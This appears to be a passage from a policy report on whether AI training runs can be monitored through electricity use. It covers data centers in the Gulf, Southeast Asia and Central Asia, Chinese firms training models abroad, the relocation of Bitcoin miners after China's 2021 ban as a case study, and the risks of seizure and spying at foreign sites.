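| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 MW in mid-November | 200 MW, due in December | 1,000 MW, within a 5,000 MW plan | None known |
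| Humain sites, Saudi Arabia | Unclear | 100 MW at Oxagon | More than 6,000 MW | None known |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | About 473 MW | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though Chinese companies have trained models in Malaysia |
| Batam, Indonesia | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Thailand | Unclear | Unclear | Large TikTok expansion | Alleged for Moonshot AI |
| Kazakhstan | Under 1 MW in a national supercomputer, otherwise unclear | First phase in Pavlodar region | 100,000 chips, or about 260 MW | None known |
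| Uzbekistan | Unclear | Unclear | Hundreds of MW | None known |

### The Gulf

The Emirati project is the largest. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a G42-led, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a 1-gigawatt first phase. According to the partners' 2025 announcement, G42 will build that first phase, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Its power is supposed to come from nuclear, solar and gas plants.

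In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site at 0 MW. Epoch AI expected it to reach 200 MW in December and the full 1,000 MW around January 2028. The promotional website UAE Preferred repeated an earlier target of the third quarter of 2026 for the first 200 MW. Epoch AI's latest satellite image is a year old and shows two partly built halls, so it is unclear whether the first 200 MW opened on time.

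Epoch AI expects that first part to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the 5×10^26 FLOP example run in about 57 days. This part would also add more than 40% to the UAE's data center capacity, which Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) puts at 476 MW. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

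*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that officials now favor a network of sites across the country over a single campus. They are considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The first phase of the campus would probably stay where it is, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

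The officials want to protect the sites from missiles, but the same measures would make them harder for a foreign monitor to find. There would be more sites to look for, and some would have no roof to photograph. Underground chips would still need substations and a way to get rid of their heat.

OpenAI is the expected user, but it is unclear whether it will train frontier models there. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described the site as a way to connect Emirati agencies and companies to advanced models, which would be inference rather than training. Gulf developers have also trained models abroad. In 2023, G42 used a supercomputer in California to train its Arabic language model, Jais.

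In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Much less is under construction. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data center developer, have started on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. In October, Humain was still looking for a contractor for another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

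Humain is building its power supply well ahead of its computing. In November it signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could support 1,000 MW of computing, and up to $293 million is for chips that need about 25 MW (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026)). An observer who estimated Humain's computing from those grid connections could overestimate it by a factor of 40.

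Humain's tenants are harder to identify. The company plans to add 84 MW of capacity with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). Of that, 50 MW is for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. That customer's share would be about 16,000 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the customer could finish the example run in about a year.

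Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) names one other tenant, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt also wants to sell computing to customers abroad from a $1 billion data center at Neom. Cloud companies rent computing to other companies, so even a complete list of Humain's tenants might not include whoever is training a model. The electricity would come from the Saudi grid, which runs mostly on gas and oil.

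### Johor and its neighbors

Data centers were consuming 7% of Singapore's electricity when the government stopped approving new ones in 2019, and developers turned to neighboring Malaysia, where land was cheap and power plentiful (Fortune, 2025). This started the growth of data centers in Johor. It is the closest known case to relocation caused by power policy, but Singapore was limiting construction, and the companies that left had no evident objection to reporting their power use. Malaysia now also requires large consumers to report theirs.

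Contracted data center capacity in Johor rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 MW, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article Wallstreetcn reprinted from the Chinese magazine Caijing. Contracted capacity includes data centers that haven't been built yet.

The largest AI site there belongs to DayOne, a Singapore company that started as the international arm of the Chinese data center operator GDS. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts it at 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, above the group's earlier projection of 490,000. At that size, it could finish the example run in less than four weeks. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site Epoch AI tracks worldwide, now draws 1,246 MW.

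Epoch AI's 473 MW estimate may be too high. It leaves out the campus's three oldest buildings and all of DayOne's second Johor campus, at Kempas, yet DayOne's *OUR MARKETS* page lists only 478 MW of certified capacity for both campuses together. The page may be out of date or omit uncertified buildings, but Epoch AI also counts the last 233 MW as operating based on how four buildings looked in April. The January figure of 240 MW is more reliable, and it would already be nearly three times the computing power in the worked example.

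It is unclear who owns the chips at Nusajaya. BeBeez, apparently reposting the trade press, reports that DayOne works with Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It also reports that DayOne was Malaysia's second-largest operator in December 2024, with 29% of built capacity, behind Bridge Data Centres with 32%. ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft and Oracle have a presence in Johor, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*.

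DayOne works with the national utility, TNB, whose grid runs mostly on coal and gas. In October 2026 the Malaysian government approved a rule that data centers must get at least 30% of their power from renewable sources, according to Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market*. New sites also need approval before they can connect to the grid. The developer Empyrion Digital obtained an electricity agreement and clearance from a government data center task force for a Johor campus, despite a national moratorium, according to TechNode Global. The Malaysian government therefore has a record of a large site's location and power allocation before the site opens.

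The American developer OpenAI has also agreed to take capacity from the company Firmus at two planned Malaysian sites, eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* reports. Firmus has planned a site in Indonesia too, but only its Australian and Singaporean sites are operating. An industry source told Nikkei Asia that Johor, Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam form the biggest "golden triangle" for AI data centers in Asia. It is unclear how much AI computing Batam has or who its main tenants are.

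### Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan

The Kazakh government opened a national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, in July 2025. Its stated speed of two exaflops corresponds to about 500 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would need roughly 80 years to finish the example run. The Data Center Valley project in the Pavlodar region is supposed to have 200 times as many chips. At 2.6 kilowatts each, they would draw about 260 MW, probably from the region's large coal-fired plants at Ekibastuz. Firebird is one of the developers, but it is unclear who the tenants will be.

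In Uzbekistan, DataVolt has announced a data center of about 12 MW in Tashkent, with hundreds of megawatts to follow. The country's grid runs mainly on gas. A 12 MW site could hold about 9,000 H100s and would need more than four years to complete the example run. It is unclear how much of the announced capacity is operating. In both countries, announced capacity exceeds known working capacity by so much that the announcements are best read as government goals.

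### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of a relocated run in June 2025. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held about 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, where the engineers planned to train a model and then take it back to China. They had spent about two months preparing the data, because it would be difficult to change once it had left China.

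Some retellings put the total at 4.8 petabytes, which would require 80 TB on every drive, about twice what the largest hard drives on sale could hold. A rented 10 Gbit/s connection could have carried 80 TB in 18 hours, so the suitcases were probably used to avoid slow or closely watched international connections rather than out of technical necessity.

At eight chips per server, the company had about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they drew about 3 MW and would have taken more than 16 years to complete the example run. The company was training a useful model but not a frontier one.

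In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that two much larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were also training their latest language models abroad, in Southeast Asian data centers leased from non-Chinese owners. The practice had grown since April, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips. Some training also stayed in China because Chinese law restricted companies from sending personal data abroad.

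The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta. The customer was a Shanghai company, INF Tech. That cluster would draw about 6 MW and take roughly seven years to complete the example run.

By August 2026, training models abroad and running inference at home had a name in China, *wai xun nei tui*. According to Wallstreetcn, China has plenty of low- and mid-range computing but too few of the high-end chips that very large training runs need, so companies rent those chips abroad and serve their users from domestic data centers. A company could transfer even a finished model with 2.8 trillion parameters to China in 75 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s connection.

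Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is that size and may be the first frontier model trained this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. He added that it "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He did not publish evidence that the Thai chips had trained Kimi K3. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

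Kratsios's accusation covers two acts with different legal standing. Buying the chips required a US license, while renting them abroad was mostly lawful until the November 2026 rule. Wallstreetcn lists three exceptions:

- The customer was on a US sanctions or restricted-party list and had no license.
- The customer hid its real owner or gave the provider false documents.
- Someone moved the chips to China.

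The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to treat remote access like an export, but the bill was still before the Senate in August.

On 12 November, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing abroad before the rules changed. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot had already approached European providers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. Moonshot's choice of Europe suggests that it was probably not trying to avoid power reporting.

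The Commerce Department's new license rule followed a week later, and suppliers reacted almost at once. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cites an industry insider who said Nvidia had told partners to pause server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lenders also delayed extending the loans of a Malaysian data center company with many Chinese clients.

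The rule could still leave large Chinese-owned sites in the region. Earlier in the year, Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok expansion that would add servers there. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert whom Yicai interviewed, expects some operators to look for other customers or turn to Chinese chips.

### How the cases came to light

No one has reported that electricity data helped expose these runs. Journalists learned of the suitcases and the Jakarta cluster from people and documents, and an American official announced the Thai case on social media. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that documents also suggest Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though the company disputes the documents. The servers would hold about 256 chips, far too few for a frontier run.

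Researchers have also looked for evidence in the models themselves, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in several Chinese models. If the method is reliable, it could expose the use of a banned chip after a model's release, provided outsiders can examine the model. It would not reveal which country the chip was in.

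The smaller cases would have been hard to detect through power monitoring anyway. The cluster in Malaysia drew about 3 MW and the one in Jakarta about 6 MW, both too little for satellites to detect, and each was inside a data center that may have had many other customers.

This record omits cases that stayed secret, and there is no good way to estimate their number. Public lists of sites cover only a minority of AI computing. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked in July had the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Most of the remainder is probably in ordinary smaller data centers, but a cluster the size of the worked example would be only 0.2% of the total and could easily be among them.

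Participants in the known cases had little reason to hide what they were doing. Landlords advertised for tenants, developers raised money from banks, and renting was usually legal. A government project in a holdout country would need none of that publicity. Reporters easily found Chinese companies in Johor, but that does not show that anyone would find such a project quickly.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

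A government has some authority over a foreign data center if one of its own companies runs it. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, and under the nationality principle a state can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. An operator knows who its customers are and how much power and computing they use, so its home state could order it to keep records, check customers' declarations or cut off a customer.

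Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this authority might extend. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing, and checked every entry themselves. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined investment of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

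| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies have few of the projects, but these include many of the expensive ones. Investment indicates computing power better than the number of projects does, but only roughly, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

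Because a large group of projects has no identified operator, American companies' share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if they operate none of those projects, to 84%, if they operate all of them. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for 75% of the money. Chinese companies' true share is probably higher than the table shows, because Richardson and colleagues found little public information about projects in China.

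Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements and most of Johor's AI construction. Adding just one later project, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, would raise the American share to 52% if OpenAI and Oracle count as its operators, or lower it to 44% if G42 does.

Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data center, and that the outcome depends on how well they can enforce their orders and how willing the company is to cooperate. For example, a host state could forbid an operator to hand over records that the operator's home state had demanded.

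Four countries have overlapping claims over DayOne's arrangement with Oracle and ByteDance. Malaysia has authority over the site, Singapore over the landlord, the United States over the cloud provider, and China over the customer. The US government could order Oracle to disclose how much computing ByteDance uses. If ByteDance rented directly from DayOne, the US would lose that option and have to rely on its control over the chips.

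Nearly all the known relocated runs belong to Chinese companies, and Beijing could order ByteDance, for example, to report a training run abroad. A monitoring coalition that included China could therefore learn about many of these runs from the Chinese government, even if Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia never joined.

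## A natural experiment: where Bitcoin miners went after China's 2021 ban

The departure of Bitcoin miners after China's 2021 ban is the best-documented case of energy-intensive computing leaving a country. Within about two months, miners had restarted much of their equipment abroad, though many seem to have stayed in China. Kazakhstan, which took the second-largest share after the United States, ran short of electricity by that autumn.

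Bitcoin miners run machines that guess trillions of numbers a second until one machine finds a number that lets its owner record the next batch of transactions and collect new coins. The machines run at full power day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a mine's power use looks much like a data center's.

### How researchers locate miners

The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. Researchers measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. A lone miner rarely wins, so most join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share out the coins. A pool's operator can see each member's internet (IP) address, which usually indicates a country.

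The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collects hashrate totals by country from several mining pools and applies the proportions to global hashrate. According to the center's description of its method, the pools in its sample had between 32% and 38% of global hashrate, and most used to have their headquarters in China.

A miner can also hide by connecting through a server in another country. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) put more than 9% of global hashrate in Ireland and Germany, but found little or no evidence that mining was growing in either. The Cambridge researchers argue that this usually distorts the location data only modestly, because a distant server delays a miner's answers and a late answer may earn nothing. After a ban, though, many miners will accept that loss to avoid being caught.

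### What happened to the shares

| Share of global hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling for well over a year before the June 2021 ban (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). The ban then cut global hashrate by 38% in a month. Hashrate reached a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, recovered to 194 EH/s by late December and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022).

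China's reported hashrate was zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could find or build that many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many miners had kept working in China behind foreign servers, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident.

The totals support this explanation. Global hashrate implied by the Cambridge figures rose by about 16 EH/s, from 121 in August to 137 in September. China's figure rose by 30, so the combined figure for all other countries must have fallen by about 14, even though Kazakhstan's was still rising. Changes in the pools' membership could account for some of the fall, but it looks as if a lot of "foreign" mining had been in China all along.

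The Chinese government tightened the ban further in September 2021, when it forbade power generators from supplying miners and told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and other digital industries (Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021)). China Daily reported that the government later considered punitive prices for people who mined on cheap household electricity.

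By late 2025 China nevertheless had 14% of global mining, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). Global hashrate had passed 1,000 EH/s by then, so 14% was about 140 EH/s, twice what China had just before the ban. Newer machines use less electricity per guess, so power use will have grown less. Officials may also have been enforcing the ban less strictly. Even so, a government with full authority over its own territory and power companies did not eliminate an industry it had banned. The Cambridge researchers list off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways miners avoided detection.

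### Kazakhstan runs short of power

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power, a border with China and, in most years, surplus electricity. Its hashrate reached 21.9 EH/s in August 2021 (dshr, 2021, *The Great Mining Migration*) and peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October.

The grid was clearly under strain before the peak. On 30 September the energy minister blamed mining for a 7% rise in electricity consumption and asked that the grid operator, KEGOC, be allowed to cut miners off in a shortage (Government of Kazakhstan (2021)). He also complained that miners used cheap Kazakh electricity and kept their profits abroad.

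In October three large power plants in the north had emergency shutdowns. Six regions had blackouts that autumn, and KEGOC began rationing power to the country's 50 registered miners, which used about 600 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cryptocurrency miners fled China for Kazakhstan, now they're causing power shortages*. But Forkast reported that KEGOC put the increase in mining load at more than 1,000 MW. The gap suggests that unregistered miners used at least 400 MW.

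KEGOC's figure fits the Cambridge data. The Antminer S19, one of the better mining machines of the time, made about 95 trillion guesses a second and drew 3.25 kilowatts. Kazakhstan's peak hashrate would have required at least 287,000 of them, drawing about 930 MW. Many miners used older machines, which would have drawn more power for the same hashrate.

Miners were not the only cause of the shortage. In February 2022 only about 15 of Kazakhstan's 20.1 gigawatts of available capacity were operating, partly because old plants needed repairs (Government of Kazakhstan (2022)). The regional blackout of January 2022 started with a short circuit at an Uzbek power plant.

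Kazakhstan's national statistics show the miners' arrival. Electricity consumption grew by 6.1% in 2021, compared with about 2% in a normal year. The extra growth comes to 4.4 TWh, or an average of 500 MW through the year, although recovery from the pandemic probably contributed. The 450 GWh AI training run in the worked example would be 0.4% of Kazakhstan's annual consumption, which is too little to pick out of a national total that normally grows by about 2% a year.

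In November, Kazakhstan's energy ministry proposed limits of 1 MW for each newly licensed mine and 100 MW for the whole country (CoinDesk, *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages*, 2021). Some miners were already leaving. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that Xive closed its farm in the south because of the power shortages. A week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 temporarily stopped others.

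Inspectors searching for unregistered miners found many that the government had missed. Over three days in February 2022, they stopped 34 illegal sites with a combined load of 202 MW, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The sites averaged about 6 MW each, below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can pick out a data center.

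By mid-March another 106 mines had closed, 51 of them by force (CoinDesk, *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close*, 2022). The government named the former president's brother and the chairman of a power company among the people involved in mining. Officials may be slow to investigate a large electricity customer with connections like these, even if they keep good records.

The authorities also confiscated equipment worth about $194 million, according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners*. Sharma (2022) cites unnamed reports that nearly a third of the legal mining farms had left the country. The Cambridge figures show a smaller decline, from 27.3 EH/s in October to 24.8 in January, but they end before the raids.

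### From notices to meters

Kazakhstan already had a disclosure rule when the miners arrived. The Ministry of Digital Development's October 2020 order, *On approval of the Rules for informing about digital mining activities*, required mining companies to report the location and planned power demand of a new site before designing it. They also had to report their consumption in megawatts every quarter, and the ministry had five days to pass location and power figures to the energy authorities. On paper, this was faster than the European Union's annual reporting is today.

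The rule failed because it depended on miners to report themselves. It applied only to companies, so individuals could mine without reporting, and it did not require a meter. A government that relied on the reports in 2021 would have known about perhaps 600 MW of a load above 1,000 MW.

Over the next two years, Kazakhstan tied disclosure to taxes and then to the power supply itself:

- A June 2021 law charged miners 1 tenge, about a quarter of a US cent, for each kilowatt-hour. In December, lawmakers required the ministry to send miners' locations and electricity volumes to the tax authority (Mondaq's *Legal alert on digital mining*).
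- An April 2022 order extended the reporting duty to sole traders and to companies that host other people's machines (PwC's *The rules for provision of information on digital mining activities were amended*). Miners also had to list their equipment, prove that they owned it and give their IP and physical addresses, according to CoinGeek's *Kazakhstan wants status reports, full disclosures from block reward miners*.
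- From January 2023 the fee ranged from 1 to 25 tenge, and a miner without a working meter paid the top rate (PwC's *New package of amendments to the Tax Code* (2022)).
- A law in force from April 2023 required licenses and created a state register of mining equipment (Republic of Kazakhstan (2023)). Companion amendments made miners install automatic meters and buy electricity within a quota, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023).

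The meter rule is the cleverest of these. At 25 tenge per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site at full load would have owed nearly $50 million a year at the exchange rate of the time. Miners had gained by not disclosing their operations under the 2020 rule, but the new one could save an honest miner with a working meter a lot of money, though miners who avoided the tax office altogether still paid nothing.

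Kazakhstan's 2023 law let miners use grid power only when there was a surplus, but exempted those that imported electricity or generated their own off the grid (CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan's President Signs Legislation to Limit Energy Usage of Crypto Mining* (2023)). This protected households from blackouts but left a gap in monitoring, because it encouraged miners to move to places where the grid operator has no meter.

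Kazakhstan now wants miners back. Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field gas* (2026) describes a plan for them to generate electricity at oil fields. Another program, in force since July 2026, lets large miners buy power from a 300 MW quota at capped prices if they give some of their coins to a state reserve. Each miner needs a data center of at least 150 MW at a single address, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026). Sites that large are easy to spot, but Pitolin's *От гаражей к дата-центрам* (2026) reports that small unlicensed miners remain a problem.

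### How far AI training resembles mining

Mining machines are much easier to move than AI hardware. An S19 weighs about 15 kilograms and needs only a power supply, air cooling and an ordinary internet connection. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne, draws over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and a new site for such racks takes around two years to build. Chinese miners were already moving with the seasons before the ban. During the rainy season of 2020, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

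But a developer that rents computing power doesn't have to move any chips. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 took only hard drives. AI training can therefore relocate as quickly as mining did if a suitable data center has free capacity. A monitoring coalition might get two years' warning of a new campus but only a few weeks' warning of a lease.

Miners can tolerate power cuts more easily than AI developers can, mainly because mining equipment is much cheaper. Each guess a miner makes is independent, so a miner loses only the time that the power is off. A training run can resume from a checkpoint and also loses little extra time, but far more expensive equipment sits idle. Sharma reports that the Kazakh authorities seized over 67,000 pieces of mining equipment, which implies an average value of about $2,900 each. If each piece drew 3 kilowatts, 100 MW of mining equipment would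 be worth roughly $100 million. In the cost model, an AI site of that size costs $4 billion, and four hours of power rationing every evening would waste about $170 million of its yearly costs.

Electricity prices also matter more to miners than to AI developers. At the cost model's electricity price, a mine would spend about two-thirds of its machines' value on power every year. The rush to Kazakh coal power is therefore poor evidence that AI developers would go wherever electricity is cheapest. Kazakhstan's unreliable grid in 2021 would have deterred most of them.

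Mining machines don't need to exchange data with each other, so an owner can divide 100 MW of them among 17 sites of 6 MW without reducing the number of guesses they make. The main phase of AI training is harder to divide because its chips do need to exchange data. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is the part of AI development most like mining.

Mining machines were also not subject to export controls like those on AI chips. Miners could ship them from China to Kazakhstan without an American license, so there was no foreign record of how many arrived. Supplier states that still require licenses for AI chips have a much better chance of spotting a frontier AI cluster before it starts running.

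Kazakhstan's response shows that new rules can come too late to affect a training run. The energy minister asked for new powers about three months after China's ban, but the licensing law took effect 22 months after the ban. A 145-day training run could have finished four times in between. Officials acted because homes were losing power, which a 130 MW site would be less likely to cause, since it would use only about 0.6% of Kazakhstan's available capacity. A host government that has invited the developer, as Kazakhstan has in its Data Center Valley project, has even less reason to write strict rules, though it should know far more about the site than Kazakhstan did about the miners.

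The Cambridge data is unreliable when miners hide their locations, and this problem is worse for AI. Miners lose income when they connect through a distant server, yet many apparently did so. Supervising a training run remotely doesn't slow it, so the address a customer logs in from is weak evidence of where the customer or the chips are. Electricity use was a better check on the miners' location. KEGOC's load figures confirmed that they were in Kazakhstan, while no such figures supported the reported mining in Ireland. A monitoring coalition could check a developer's declared location in the same way if the host country's grid operator shared its readings.

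## Incident records and threat assessments: seizure, spying, theft and attack

A developer that trains a model abroad exposes the site and the model to the host government, spies and the host's enemies. Attack is the best publicly documented of these dangers, because Iran repeatedly hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Theft of model weights is much less well documented, but it could cost a developer more than losing the whole site.

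If these dangers are large, few developers would choose a country just because nobody there monitors electricity use. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026), which opens a nine-month research project, asks which AI workloads can go to which countries and on what conditions. It describes the risks of theft, the host's legal powers, dependence on the host and physical attack, but doesn't yet rank them or answer the question.

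### Seizure

A host state can take ownership of a data center through expropriation. It can also leave the owner in place and appoint a manager, or order the operator to give computing time to a customer of the government's choice. It can shut the site down by cutting the power, withdrawing a permit or holding spare parts at customs. Where the state controls the electricity supplier, as in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Uzbekistan, the government can simply order the supplier to cut the power.

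A host government gains little from an idle data center, so a shutdown is mainly useful as a threat. Seizing a site and running it is harder than shutting it down, since the host needs a supply of replacement chips and people who know the software. A government that wants computing power would usually do better to leave the operator in place and demand a share of the capacity.

No host state is known to have seized a large AI data center. The closest recent comparison is the case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. Wingtech kept its shares and the factories kept running. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers ran short of chips, and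 the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

A country with a good reputation for protecting property took control of a foreign technology company almost overnight. The owner's home state got the order suspended in seven weeks by pressuring the host country in ways the company could not have done alone.

Other owners have fared worse. In April 2023 Russia put the Russian power plants of Fortum, a Finnish energy company, under state management, and Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion. Some governments do compensate owners. When Venezuela nationalized the telephone company CANTV in 2007, Verizon received about $572 million for its stake, somewhat less than a private buyer had offered the year before.

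In a typical investment treaty, two states promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation and let them take disputes to international arbitrators. The United States has such a treaty with Kazakhstan but none in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia or Indonesia. A company can sometimes still get protection by investing through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host state. Many treaties make an exception for essential security, which a government could easily invoke over frontier AI.

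Even a good claim can take many years. The main shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company, began arbitration against Russia in 2005 and won $50 billion in 2014, but they were still trying to collect it more than a decade later. A contract with the host can name neutral arbitrators and promise stable rules, but if the host breaks it, the developer would still get money at best, long after a 145-day training run would have ended. A developer that rents may have no investment for a treaty to protect, only a claim against its landlord.

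The better safeguards make seizure unattractive. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to invest in data centers in the United States in return for American chips. Washington could freeze those assets in a dispute. The hardware also loses value quickly. At the 100 MW site in the cost model, chips and other IT equipment cost $2.8 billion and last four years, so a host that waited two years would seize equipment worth about half that. Giving the chips to a new user could also break American export rules and cut off the next delivery.

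### Spying

Spies can learn from a data center without taking anything the owner would miss. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) are most worried about colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building. They report that more than 90% of public data centers work this way and that these hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company could be training a model inches from the servers of a Chinese company that must cooperate with Beijing's intelligence services.

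Tenants in a shared building rely on locked racks, cameras and access logs. But short-term contractors often swap servers, and landlords rarely tell tenants who the others are. A person with regular access could plant a device or replace a part with an altered one. Flaws in shared software also sometimes let one tenant see another's work.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) paper based partly on contributions from 21 security experts, warns that electrical and other emissions from AI chips may reveal secrets, and that outside researchers can't easily test for this because the designs are proprietary. It also finds that responsibility for many defenses falls between the chipmaker, the builder and the operator.

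Shah and Feldman's main example is a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance. That fear is weak evidence about how often spying succeeds. Stronger evidence comes from August 2022, when an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said that a second employee, who fled to Saudi Arabia, had looked up data on thousands of accounts. Both men worked in California, and a government can put much more pressure on technicians who live in its own territory and depend on it for visas, licenses or their families' safety.

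A host country can also demand access by law. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted backups, according to press reports, and the next month Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new British users. Brookings points out that even close allies have their own laws and intelligence priorities. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that predates the Iran war, says the UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed a possible remedy called "digital embassies", where a foreign government or company would keep its data under its own country's law. That would settle which law applies in ordinary disputes, but the host would still control the land, the electricity supply and the police.

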